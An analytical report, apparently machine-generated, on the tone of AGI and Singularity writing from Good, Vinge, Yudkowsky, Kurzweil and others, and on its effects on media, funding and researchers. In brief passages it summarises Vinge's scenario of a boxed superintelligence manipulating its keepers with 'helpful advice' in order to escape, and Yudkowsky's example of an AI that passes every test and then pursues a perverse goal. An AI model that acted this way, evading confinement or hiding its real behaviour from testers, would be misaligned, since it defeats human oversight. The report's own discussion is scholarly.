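# The Rhetoric and Tone of AGI and Singularity Writing, and Its Effects on Media, Public Opinion, Funding and Researchers

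## What AGI and Singularity writing is, and how its tone could have effects

Writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the technological singularity consists of books, essays, open letters and blog posts about machines that match or exceed human intelligence and what they would mean for people. Its modern form dates from the 1960s, but it has older forerunners. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and concluded that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*).

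Some authors in this tradition warn of catastrophe from advanced AI, while others promise abundance, immortality or transcendence. Both treat advanced AI as near and decisive, and this report calls both kinds of work "urgent writing". Gradualists expect advanced AI to arrive and take effect over years or decades, without a sudden break. Whether any of these authors turn out to be right is a separate question from how their style affects the journalists, voters, funders and AI researchers who read them or hear of them indirectly.

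### The terms

AGI usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at about human level or above, though definitions vary. Fisher and Severini define it more loosely, as AI that can match or surpass human intelligence "across a range of different tasks". Two people using these different definitions can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Superintelligence means an intellect far above the best humans in nearly every field.

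The intelligence explosion is a proposed route to superintelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

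Those steps don't guarantee that the process keeps going. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of the idea and later one of its best-known alarmists, wrote that this depends on the average number of further improvements, of similar size, that each improvement sets off. If that number is k, one improvement leads to 1 + k + k² + … improvements in all. The total is 2 if k is 0.5 and 10 if k is 0.9, and then the process stops. If k is 1 or more, the sum is unbounded, and improvement continues until it meets a physical limit. The strong form of the claim is that k exceeds 1, as in a supercritical nuclear chain reaction.

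In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. *Existential Risk* restates this definition, the second half of which can apply to a world in which nobody has died. Vinge (1993) described something close to this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* when he wrote that extinction "may not be the scariest possibility" and pictured human-level minds working as components inside larger ones.

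### Three meanings of "Singularity"

"Singularity" causes more confusion than the other terms. Fisher and Severini, citing the researcher Anders Sandberg, report nine overlapping theories of it. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute post identifies three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

One school uses "singularity" to mean machines that improve themselves, which is the same idea as Good's intelligence explosion. Another uses it to mean unpredictability, the sense that Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction author, gave the word. On this view, predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as intelligent as it is, just as predicting a chess computer's moves requires playing at its level. In the strong version, the future after such a mind appears can't be forecast at all. The third school, which the inventor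 Ray Kurzweil made popular, uses the word to mean accelerating returns. Technology helps produce more technology, so change speeds up. In the strong version, it does so along a curve smooth enough for a forecaster to date the arrival of AI.

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster might extrapolate Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, well after machines become smarter than people. This forecast assumes that the world after that point is predictable, which contradicts the strong unpredictability claim. It also assumes that progress keeps its old pace once machines do the designing, which contradicts the strong self-improvement claim.

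Writers still mix up Vinge's and Kurzweil's senses of "singularity". In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that AI was already past the "event horizon", the boundary of a black hole from beyond which no light returns. That image comes from Vinge's sense of the word. In July 2026 Altman announced that the singularity had come, but he described it as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is Kurzweil's sense.

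### The main texts

- 1965: Good publishes his speculations on the ultraintelligent machine.
- 1988: Hans Moravec, a roboticist, presents intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and successors in *Mind Children*.
- 1993: Vinge forecasts greater-than-human intelligence by 2030 and the end of the human era.
- 1996: Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announces his essay *Staring Into The Singularity*, with the motto "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"
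- 2000: Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, warns readers of *Wired* about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology.
- 2005: Kurzweil dates human-level AI to 2029 and the Singularity to 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near*.
- 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate in blog posts whether the change will be sudden and local or gradual and widespread.
- 2014: Bostrom analyses how a superintelligent machine might emerge and threaten humanity in *Superintelligence*.
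- 2025: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for halting the race to superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Tone in five elements

Tone is how an author expresses a claim, as distinct from the claim itself. A reader can check five elements of tone in the text: the author's stated certainty, the deadline, the stakes, the imagery and the action the author demands. The comparison below covers two of the founding texts.

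| Element | Good, 1965 | Vinge, 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated certainty | "More probable than not" | If the Singularity can happen, "it will" |
| Deadline | The end of the twentieth century | Between 2005 and 2030 |
| Stakes | The survival of man | The end of the human era, possibly extinction |
| Imagery | A deus ex machina in man's own image | An avalanche, a runaway, an opaque wall across the future |
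| Action demanded | Build the machine early | Set the initial conditions well; pursue research that joins people and computers |

Good's abstract opens with human survival and presents the danger as failing to build the machine soon enough. Writers who describe high stakes can make opposite demands. Their demands can also be independent of how certain they are about the outcome. By the time he wrote *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) had accepted that superhuman minds might take people apart for spare atoms. He wrote that his dedication to the Singularity was "fairly unaffected" as the probabilities of the various outcomes ranged between 0% and 90%.

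Certainty can vary even within a single text. In his abstract, Vinge states without qualification that the means to create superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years. Several pages later, he allows that "maybe it won't happen at all". He reports that a minority at a 1992 workshop thought single neurons might compute far more than most people believed, in which case the hardware of the day could fall short of the brain's computing power by a factor of ten billion. A journalist who read only the abstract would think Vinge more certain than he is in the full essay.

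Deadlines and stakes are partly content and partly tone. Forecasts for 2030 and 2060 are different claims, however they are worded. Tone includes whether the author puts the date in the first sentence or in an appendix, and gives the early end of a range or its middle.

An invented forecast shows that tone can change while the probability stays put. In a calm tone it might read:

> There is a 20% chance that by 2040 AI systems will be able to do most of the work that scientists do. If they can, research will go faster and many scientists will need other jobs. Governments should review the evidence every two years.

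The same forecast in an urgent tone:

> One in five. Those are the odds that by 2040 machines will be able to do most of the work that scientists do. If the dice fall that way, research will race ahead like a train without a driver, and scientists by the thousand will be looking for other jobs. Governments must act now, before the door closes.

Both forecasts give the same event, year and probability, so anyone scoring them in 2040 would have to give them the same mark. The urgent version doesn't state the remaining four-in-five chance, and it adds images of a train, dice and a door. It also gives different advice, so an experimenter who wanted to test imagery alone would need to end both paragraphs with the same sentence.

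### The supposed path of influence

People who think that tone has consequences usually expect the press to cover a book or essay, the coverage to raise public concern, and that concern to influence the officials and funders who decide which research gets money. AI researchers can be influenced at any stage, since they may read the original, the coverage or both.

There is at least testimony for several of these links. Joy dates his unease to autumn 1998, when he met Kurzweil at a technology conference, so Kurzweil's promises helped to prompt Joy's warning. The science-fiction writer Robert Sawyer recalls in *Bill Joy, 15 years on* (Sawyer, 2015) that the Canadian *Globe and Mail* asked him for a reply to Joy's essay and ran it on 16 March 2000, the same week the essay appeared. Reading a text can also lead someone to become a researcher. Yudkowsky describes borrowing a book by Vinge from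 the library, reading one sentence about a point where extrapolation breaks down, and immediately deciding what he would do with his life. Within months he had published *Staring Into The Singularity*, large parts of which were wrong by his own account.

The clearest case of a text reaching a senior official came in 2023. In late May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a short statement warning of extinction from AI, signed by many prominent researchers. Less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a set of initiatives on the global governance of AI. According to Fisher and Severini, he framed them as a direct response to the statement. He also presented the warning as the view of "scientists and experts" in general, although experts disagreed about whether AGI would harm humanity and whether it was coming at all.

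Claims change as they travel in this way. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky mocks a fourth sense of "Singularity", which he calls Apocalyptism. In his account, someone reads a blog post about a newspaper article, misses all three actual theses, and concludes that some "crazy nerds" expect an unspecified huge event. Such a reader is not directly exposed to the original author's tone.

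Evidence about wealthy and powerful readers is harder to interpret. *Superintelligence* became a *New York Times* bestseller, earned Bostrom a profile in *The New Yorker* and, as Fisher and Severini note, won endorsements from Altman, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. These endorsements show that the readers approved of the book, but not whether it changed how they spent their money. This kind of writing also puts some readers off. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted by Fisher and Severini, observed in 2007 that the "vast majority" of academic and industry AI researchers remained deeply sceptical of optimistic rhetoric like Kurzweil's.

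### Why the effect of tone is hard to isolate

Content tends to change along with tone. Fisher and Severini distinguish a strong belief in transformative AI, that it is inevitable, from a weak one, that it is probable. If the strong version moves a reader to act, the cause may be its confident tone or its bolder claim, which are hard to separate because they appear in the same sentence.

Real events also make the effect of tone hard to isolate. Geoffrey Hinton, then the most cited researcher in computer and cognitive science, left Google over his fears about AI in the same month that the extinction statement appeared with his signature. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had been public for half a year. Guterres may have been responding to the statement's wording, to the standing of its signatories, or to products his audience was already using.

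Technical progress and funding can also shape the rhetoric. Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and a laboratory with a very large budget has good reason to describe its goal in grand terms. The rhetoric may then affect progress. Fisher and Severini argue that states and companies convinced that AGI is inevitable will race to build it first, and that if it does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

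Fisher and Severini suspect a similar loop in the surveys that Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* in place of Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments. Earlier Singularity writing may have shaped the respondents' answers, which then made later writing seem scientifically credible. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters ran, and the more recent survey had a response rate of 31%. The suspicion is reasonable but unconfirmed, because Fisher and Severini have no measure of what the respondents had read.

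A writer's temperament may shape both tone and belief. Hinton has said that optimists and pessimists about AI ultimately differ in disposition, and he attributed his own worry to being "mildly depressed". If gloomy people both write darkly and expect the worst, anyone who compares dark writers with calm ones will attribute to tone some of what temperament causes.

A randomised experiment avoids most of these obstacles for one part of the path. An experimenter can give half of a group the calm paragraph about scientists and the other half the urgent one, then ask everyone the same questions. Comparing the two halves' answers shows how the wording affects readers in the minutes after reading. Researchers studying how decades of books affected a government's research budget have only dates, documents and the recollections of the people involved.

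## The case for urgent warnings

Authors who choose an urgent tone usually justify it by arguing that the danger is real, that people have to act before anyone can prove it, and that calm wording would lead readers to underestimate it. Several early texts used this argument to call for speed, while later ones use it to call for a halt.

### The warnings and what they ask for

Good opened his 1965 paper with the line that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He then argued that designing such a machine would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, and he offered a "subassembly" theory of the physical basis of what he called meaning and recall. He adapted the theory from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed that groups of brain cells act together as units of thought.

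Vinge thought that Good had described the runaway correctly but had ignored its worst consequences. Such a machine, he wrote in 1993, would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. Another writer, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

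Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent the Singularity. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a government that banned one would only ensure that somebody else got it first. He also doubted that confining the machine would work, and asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and within a few such years the prisoner could offer "helpful advice" that also made escape possible. Designers could build rules into the machine instead, but he thought rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would prefer the dangerous version. If he was right, a warning could at best influence how the Singularity began.

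Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that new technologies were threatening to make humans "an endangered species". He drew a lesson from the scientists who built the atomic bomb, whose project had moved fast and gathered its own momentum. He wanted his colleagues to think more beforehand and to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014) in a much more restrained style. In a passage reproduced by the e-book service Bookmate, he introduces Good as a wartime colleague of Alan Turing who "might have been the first to enunciate the essential aspects of this scenario". Hedges like "might have been" run through the book, but its argument is as grave as Joy's. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the book as a more developed version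 of arguments that Yudkowsky had already made. In their classic form, these arguments start from a very sudden rise in one system's abilities, which would give it a decisive advantage over everyone else. If its goals conflicted with human ones, nobody could correct it. *The New Yorker*'s profile of Bostrom, *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), had the words "utopia or destruction" in its subheading, so readers who first encountered his ideas there saw the two extremes before the hedges.

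In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a passage quoted on Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone will die. The claim gives no date or probability for someone building one, but it allows no doubt about what would follow. Their reason is that nobody knows how to align such a system, that is, to make its actions serve human interests. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the book's website, they add that they would think it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, but they object to racing to create them.

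A reviewer in the New Statesman (2025) called the book "science-fiction as much as it is polemic" and read it as a complaint about a present in which people die. The reviewer may be right about the genre, but that doesn't settle whether the book's conditional claim is true. Others, including Goertzel, dispute the claim itself.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In 1996 Yudkowsky expected computers to match the brain in 2021 and wrote, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner." *Staring Into The Singularity*, whose opening lines Papworth (2005) copied onto her blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, starts from the rule that computing speed doubles every two years. Yudkowsky reasoned that once AIs do the research, each doubling would take two years of their own working time. After one doubling they would work twice as fast, so the next would take one calendar year, the one after that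 six months, and so on. The intervals (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to four years, at the end of which speed would be infinite.

Papworth compared this to an old joke that Elvis impersonators, whose numbers had supposedly grown from 170 to 85,000, would at that rate make up a third of the world's population by 2019. The joke is a reasonable objection, because a doubling rule holds only while its causes last, and Yudkowsky gave no reason in those lines to think they would last to infinity.

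Ten days after announcing the essay, Yudkowsky wrote to a technologist who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. In the letter, *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he estimated that the human brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second and that computers of the day performed 10¹². Closing that 100,000-fold gap takes about 17 doublings, or 25 years at one doubling every eighteen months. The ever-faster doublings after that take three more years, which gives his date for the Singularity, about 2025. He told the technologist that human history "ends in less than thirty years". A few lines later he called the arguments behind the forecast "actually totally implausible", though he thought they were too pessimistic in one respect and too optimistic in another.

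Yudkowsky's hurry had a moral basis. He thought that if moral truths exist, a superintelligence would discover them and act on them, and that if none exist, a world destroyed by a machine is worth no less than the present one, so he should build it in either case. He also believed he was in a race with nanotechnology. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* recounts that in 1999 he expected transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010", thought its deliberate misuse virtually certain, and wanted superintelligence to arrive first. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set out the steps for getting there and proposed an institution to carry them out. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, followed in July 2000.

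In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates his reversal to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and worked out what they would have done. By then he already accepted that designers had to make AI friendly to people, but he wrote that he hadn't felt he could fail. He had treated the future as indestructible, as a teenager without a seat belt treats his own life. Now he saw that "Nature was allowed to kill me", even if he had excellent arguments for taking a risk and his project was the best available. He argued that clever reasons for stepping on ground that might hide a landmine don't make it safe, and that someone as ignorant as he had been could only have saved himself by refusing to move until he knew the ground was safe.

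He also explained why stopping had been hard. Other AGI researchers respected people who were ready to write code, so he lost status by admitting that he wasn't. Researchers could easily imagine a rival reaching the goal first, but he suspected they found it much harder to imagine killing six billion people by mistake.

The reversal changed Yudkowsky's demands and his imagery. In 1996 he used exclamation marks and infinities, and later he wrote of a loaded gun and the thud of bodies. His air of certainty changed less. A reader named Cormac commented under the 2008 essay that Yudkowsky, despite being open about his mistakes, still wrote like "someone who's never once before admitted a failure".

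Yudkowsky's tone also varied with the occasion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), which he wrote with Salamon and colleagues, soberly described their institute's aim to "reduce the risk of a catastrophe". In an answer for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he wrote that having to get anything in AI right on the first try "should properly result in terrified screams". By 2022 he was publicly putting the chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone at close to 100%. He had also sounded sure in 1996, when he wanted to hurry along a machine that he now expects to be fatal, so readers could not have judged from his confidence which view to believe.

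### Testing the three premises

The easiest premise to defend is that the risk is not negligible. According to Gizmodo, Good assigned a small positive probability to the existence of God, because someone who starts out completely certain can't learn from any evidence. The same reasoning counts against setting the risk from AI at zero. But a probability can be above zero and still too small to matter, so the premise needs an argument about AI in particular. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* accepts that there is one. It warns people against relying on Yudkowsky's estimates, but holds that misaligned AI deserves "extremely serious attention", plausibly more than any other existential risk. It also finds large gaps in the arguments as they stood in the early 2010s, when Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50%. It therefore supports treating the risk as serious, but well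 short of certain.

Those who favor acting before there is proof argue that the proof would be the disaster itself. In his answer for Edge, Yudkowsky imagines programmers who train an AI on examples of happy, smiling people. At first the AI makes people smile, and the method appears to work in every test. Once it is capable enough, the AI invents molecular nanotechnology and covers the universe with microscopic smiley faces. Nothing the programmers observed beforehand would have warned them. Vinge also expected the triggering event to surprise even the researchers involved.

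This reasoning is strongest if AI's abilities jump suddenly. If they grow gradually, weaker systems may fail in similar ways while people can still correct them, so waiting for evidence is less risky. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement setting off an intelligence explosion after a few deep insights. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data, and *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* reports that many people in the field no longer find the arguments for a sudden jump compelling. Even if progress is gradual, some action would have to come early, because governments can take years to write a law or set up an inspectorate.

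The premise that people should act before they have proof also leaves open what they should do. In 1999 Yudkowsky argued that people "cannot just sit back and wait" for nanotechnology to destroy them, and concluded that they should build superintelligence quickly. Good's opening sentence has the same structure. To conclude instead that people should stop building superintelligence, an author has to add that stopping lowers the risk. Vinge gave a reason to doubt this when he argued that a ban hands the technology to whoever ignores it. An effectively enforced international halt would meet his objection, but whether governments could achieve one is a political question that urgency does not settle.

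The least secure premise is that lay readers take calm wording to mean low probability. It is plausible, because people who believe they are in mortal danger rarely sound relaxed. For example, few readers could have guessed from the tone of the abstract that Yudkowsky and colleagues published in 2010 that Yudkowsky thought catastrophe about as likely as not. However, the abstract could have removed much of the ambiguity by calmly stating a probability of about 50%.

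Urgent wording can also mislead. A reader who expects campaigners to exaggerate may discount an alarmed author and end up with a lower estimate than a calm author would have produced. If readers discount everyone this way, each new author has to sound more alarmed than the last to get the same effect. Researchers have measured how a talk based on the 2025 book affects its audience, but testing how tone changes readers' estimates would mean giving them the same claim in two tones and asking what probability they think the author has in mind.

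### When to risk a false alarm

A simple calculation brings the premises together. Let p be the probability of disaster, L the loss that a warning would avert if the disaster were on its way, and C the cost of a false alarm. Warning is worthwhile if

p × L > (1 − p) × C

L is smaller than the whole loss, because most warnings don't succeed. If a disaster would do 100,000 units of harm and a warning has a one in a hundred chance of preventing it, L is 1,000. Suppose C, the harm from a false alarm, is 1. At p = 1%, the left side is 10 and the right side is 0.99, so the author should warn. The two sides are equal when p = C ÷ (C + L), which is about 0.1% with these figures, so even a remote danger justifies a warning if its probability is above that.

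A false alarm can do more harm than that. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* lists neglect of other risks, anxiety among people who take the warning seriously, and a reputation for irrationality that drives away recruits. A false alarm that delays useful technology also harms the people who would have benefited from it.

Lost credibility can outweigh all of these. Suppose another danger has a 10% chance of arising later, a warning about it would also avert 1,000 units, and people who remember the false alarm are half as likely to listen. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50 units, which raises C from 1 to 51.

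| Probability of disaster | Benefit, p × L | False-alarm cost if C = 1 | False-alarm cost if C = 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.99 | 50.5 |
| 5% | 50 | 0.95 | 48.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.9 | 45.9 |

The break-even point has moved from 0.1% to 4.9%, so the author should now stay silent at 1%, and the warning is barely worthwhile at 5%.

Counting credibility also addresses a familiar problem in arguments about extinction, which is that a large enough L would justify sounding the alarm about practically any imagined danger. The review in the New Statesman mentions a hoped-for future of 10⁸⁷ digital minds. If L is that large and a false alarm does as much harm as the deaths of all eight billion people now alive, the break-even probability is about 8 in 10⁷⁸. But if the later danger threatens the same future, the credibility needed to prevent it is worth 5% of L on the assumptions above, however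 large L becomes, so the break-even probability never falls below about 4.8%.

An author can also warn calmly, instead of urgently or not at all. Suppose a calm warning averts 600 units of harm if it proves true and causes 5 if it proves false, since a measured forecast does less damage to its author's reputation. An urgent warning averts 1,000 and causes 51. The calm warning is better than silence once p, the probability that the warning is true, exceeds about 0.8%. The urgent warning is better than the calm one only when p × 400 exceeds (1 − p) × 46, which happens above roughly 10%. An author who puts the risk at 5% should therefore warn calmly, even though an urgent warning would be slightly better than none.

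These numbers are invented, and different ones would move the thresholds. The extra 400 units exist only if urgent wording gets more people to act, which the premise about lay readers is supposed to establish. If urgent wording averts no more harm than calm wording, the calm warning is the better choice at every probability short of certainty. If it averts much more, someone who shares Yudkowsky's estimate has good reason to write as he does.

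### Failed deadlines

Critics reply that writers who issue urgent warnings have already lost their credibility. The forecasts below all included dates, and the ones from 1999 and 2001 appear in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*.

| Author and year | Forecast | Latest date | State in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Did not happen |
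| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | The end of human history | November 2026 | Seven weeks left |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Transformative nanotechnology, with extinction as the default result | 2010 | Did not happen |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | His own team's AI surpasses humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2020 | Did not happen |

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass famines that never came. World population doubled while agricultural efficiency tripled. The newsletter also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that children conceived in 2022 have only "a fair chance" of "living to see kindergarten". That forecast can't be judged yet, because those children will start kindergarten in about 2027 or 2028. Even then it will be hard to disprove, since a fair chance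 of survival is compatible with all of them surviving.

The nanotechnology forecast damages Yudkowsky's credibility the most. In 1999 he was very confident that nanotechnology would soon kill everyone by default, which is close to what he now says about AI. The 2022 critic uses the forecast to argue that people should give his estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who has studied the subject for a long time. This is the loss of credibility described in the calculation, with nanotechnology as the false alarm and AI as the later danger.

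Defenders can point out that the critic calls the examples cherry-picked and says a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. Yudkowsky was also only about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast, though the critic doesn't think that excuses it. More importantly, a missed date is mainly evidence that the author misjudged the timing. A machine that would be lethal in 2010 would still be lethal in 2040, and the 2025 book's central claim includes no date that could turn out to be wrong.

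Extinction warnings also have a selection problem, because nobody would be left to score a correct one. Every extinction warning that anyone can score has therefore failed, whether the true risk is large or small, so their poor record doesn't count against them. The same defense doesn't apply to failed intermediate forecasts, such as nanotechnology by 2010 or an AI from the Singularity Institute by 2020, because people could have seen those come true.

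Vinge's forecast has aged better than the others. In a July 2010 talk, *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) stood by his original window and called the Singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the fairly near future. The qualifier "non-catastrophic" would excuse a miss if a war or other disaster halted technical progress. The window is still open, but that isn't evidence that he was right. Vinge gave calendar years to avoid the ambiguity of "within thirty years", so his critics will be able to hold him to the forecast from January 2031. People may still disagree about whether the Singularity has occurred, as Altman's announcement of July 2026 already shows.

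## The promise of a transformed humanity and its likeness to religious apocalypse

Moravec, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis also expected machines to surpass people, but mostly welcomed it. In their accounts, people could leave their bodies behind, stop dying and share in the machines' intelligence. Scholars of religion have noticed that Jewish and Christian writers have told a similar story about the end of the world for some two thousand years.

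### What the three authors promise

Moravec starts from the waste of death, which destroys everything a person has learned. In *Mind Children* (1988) he proposes uploading, or copying a mind from the brain into a machine. The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, explains that Moravec locates a person's identity in a pattern of neural activity, so an accurate enough copy is as good as the original. On this view, powerful computers could even bring the dead back to life by simulating them. In *Robot* (1999) Moravec describes an earlier stage, in which machines let people live in a "comfortable tribalism" on Earth. Later, machine minds spread across the universe and turn it into an enormous thinking computer.

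In *The Artilect War* (2005), de Garis expected a fight first, between the Cosmists, who want to build "artilects", or artificial intellects, and the Terrans, who don't. He calls the machines "godlike" in the subtitle. According to Geraci, de Garis argues that building artilects is morally good and suggests that their rise may be inherent in the laws of physics.

Kurzweil is the most specific of the three. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecast that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines, an event he considers inevitable. His tone is more playful than that of the warnings. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) opens by promising readers $40 trillion for understanding the essay. Much later, he explains that "you" was plural and calculates that the $20 trillion stock market would triple, growing by $40 trillion,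 if everyone accepted his view of progress.

### How the law extrapolates

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that technology, like biological evolution, speeds up exponentially because each stage helps build the next. He adds that people spend more on a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of growth itself rises.

His main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, which shows how much computing speed $1,000 would buy. By his reckoning, the speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He fits a curve to the data in which $1,000 buys 10ᴱ calculations per second, where

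E = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11

E is −5 in 1900 and 9.4 in 2000. Kurzweil estimates that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second. The total is 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, or an E of about 16.3. The curve reaches that level in late 2023 and the combined capacity of ten billion brains around 2049. If the brain is a thousand times more complex than he thinks, the first date is only about nine years later.

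The obvious objection is that exponential growth runs out, as it does when rabbits fill a new habitat. Kurzweil replies that each computing technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off, and that a new technology then takes over. Integrated circuits were the fifth such technology, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He expected their improvement under Moore's Law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. His defense is better than the one Yudkowsky offered for his doublings in 1996 because it gives a reason for growth to continue, but it still relies on four past changeovers to predict that the next one will arrive on time.

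Kurzweil then extends the law from computing to progress in general, which he says doubles in speed every decade. He concludes that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The figure matches a sum that counts each decade at its final speed (20 + 40 + 80 + … + 10,240 = 20,460 years). If the speed rose smoothly within each decade, the total would be about 14,800 years. A larger problem is that progress in general has no agreed unit, unlike computing speed, which is easily measured in calculations per second.

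### From computing power to immortality

The computing curve by itself predicts only that calculation will become cheap. Kurzweil accepts that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence and proposes to get the software by copying the brain's design. Researchers would first scan frozen brains slice by slice. By about 2030, robots the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries of living people and record every connection.

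Kurzweil calls uploading a "more controversial application" of the same scans. Engineers would re-create one person's brain, including its memories, on a computer, rather than learn general principles from many brains. The person would be immortal if the resulting "mind file" could be backed up and moved to new hardware, as people move documents to a new computer. He adds that someone would have to maintain the file, because old data become unreadable.

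Kurzweil's evidence gets weaker with each step. He can point to trends in the resolution of scanners and the size of machines. He cites an experiment as evidence that artificial neurons can stand in for biological ones. Researchers connected some to neurons from spiny lobsters, and the mixed network behaved like a natural one, but it was far simpler than a human brain. He has no trend to support the claim that the person survives the copying.

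Kurzweil openly acknowledges that an uploaded copy of him might not be him. If engineers copied him in his sleep, then woke him and said they no longer needed his old brain, he would protest that the copy can't be him because he is still here. But if surgeons replaced his neurons a few at a time, he would feel like the same man throughout, even though he would end up with the same artificial brain and no biological one. Kurzweil leaves the puzzle unsolved, and he also holds that no objective test can show whether anything is conscious. A reader could therefore accept everything on his computing chart and still doubt that uploading would save anyone from death.

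### Geraci's thesis

In ancient apocalypses such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, good people suffer in a world corrupted by evil. God will soon defeat that evil, as he has always planned, and the faithful will live in a new kingdom in glorified bodies. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) argues that popular books on robotics repeat this pattern with scientific authority in place of divine authority. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) lists four elements of the pattern. The first passage in the table is from Kurzweil's 2001 essay, and Geraci quotes the others.

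| Element | Ancient apocalypse | Passage about AI |
|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Good against evil | Kurzweil: when "our human hardware crashes", our software dies with it |
| Alienation | The good suffer in a corrupt world | Moravec, *Mind Children*: the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" in death |
| An imminent new world | God's kingdom, soon and certain | Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near*: "dumb" matter becomes "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence" |
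| Purified bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*: "a virtual body will do just fine" |

Geraci and Robinson also find a parallel in the order of events. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem appears. In the AI version, technology produces a paradise on Earth before machines replace biological life.

The likeness to religious apocalypse is close, but it varies between authors. The engineer Kevin Warwick, whom Geraci counts among the supporting authors, expected people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Kurzweil is less hostile to the body than Geraci's thesis implies. He expected it to be "a common scenario" for people to enhance their biological brains and keep their bodies, and he warned that a disembodied mind "will quickly get depressed". The scholar Syed Mustafa Ali has criticised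 Geraci for leaving out the history of race and colonialism.

Geraci also claims that belief in uploading results from the Jewish and Christian apocalyptic beliefs that pervade Western culture. Similarities between religious texts and writing about uploading can't establish this on their own, because people everywhere fear death, and engineers who had never heard of Revelation might still hope to escape it through technology. A fairer test is to look at engineers in a culture with a different religious background.

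### The comparison with Japan

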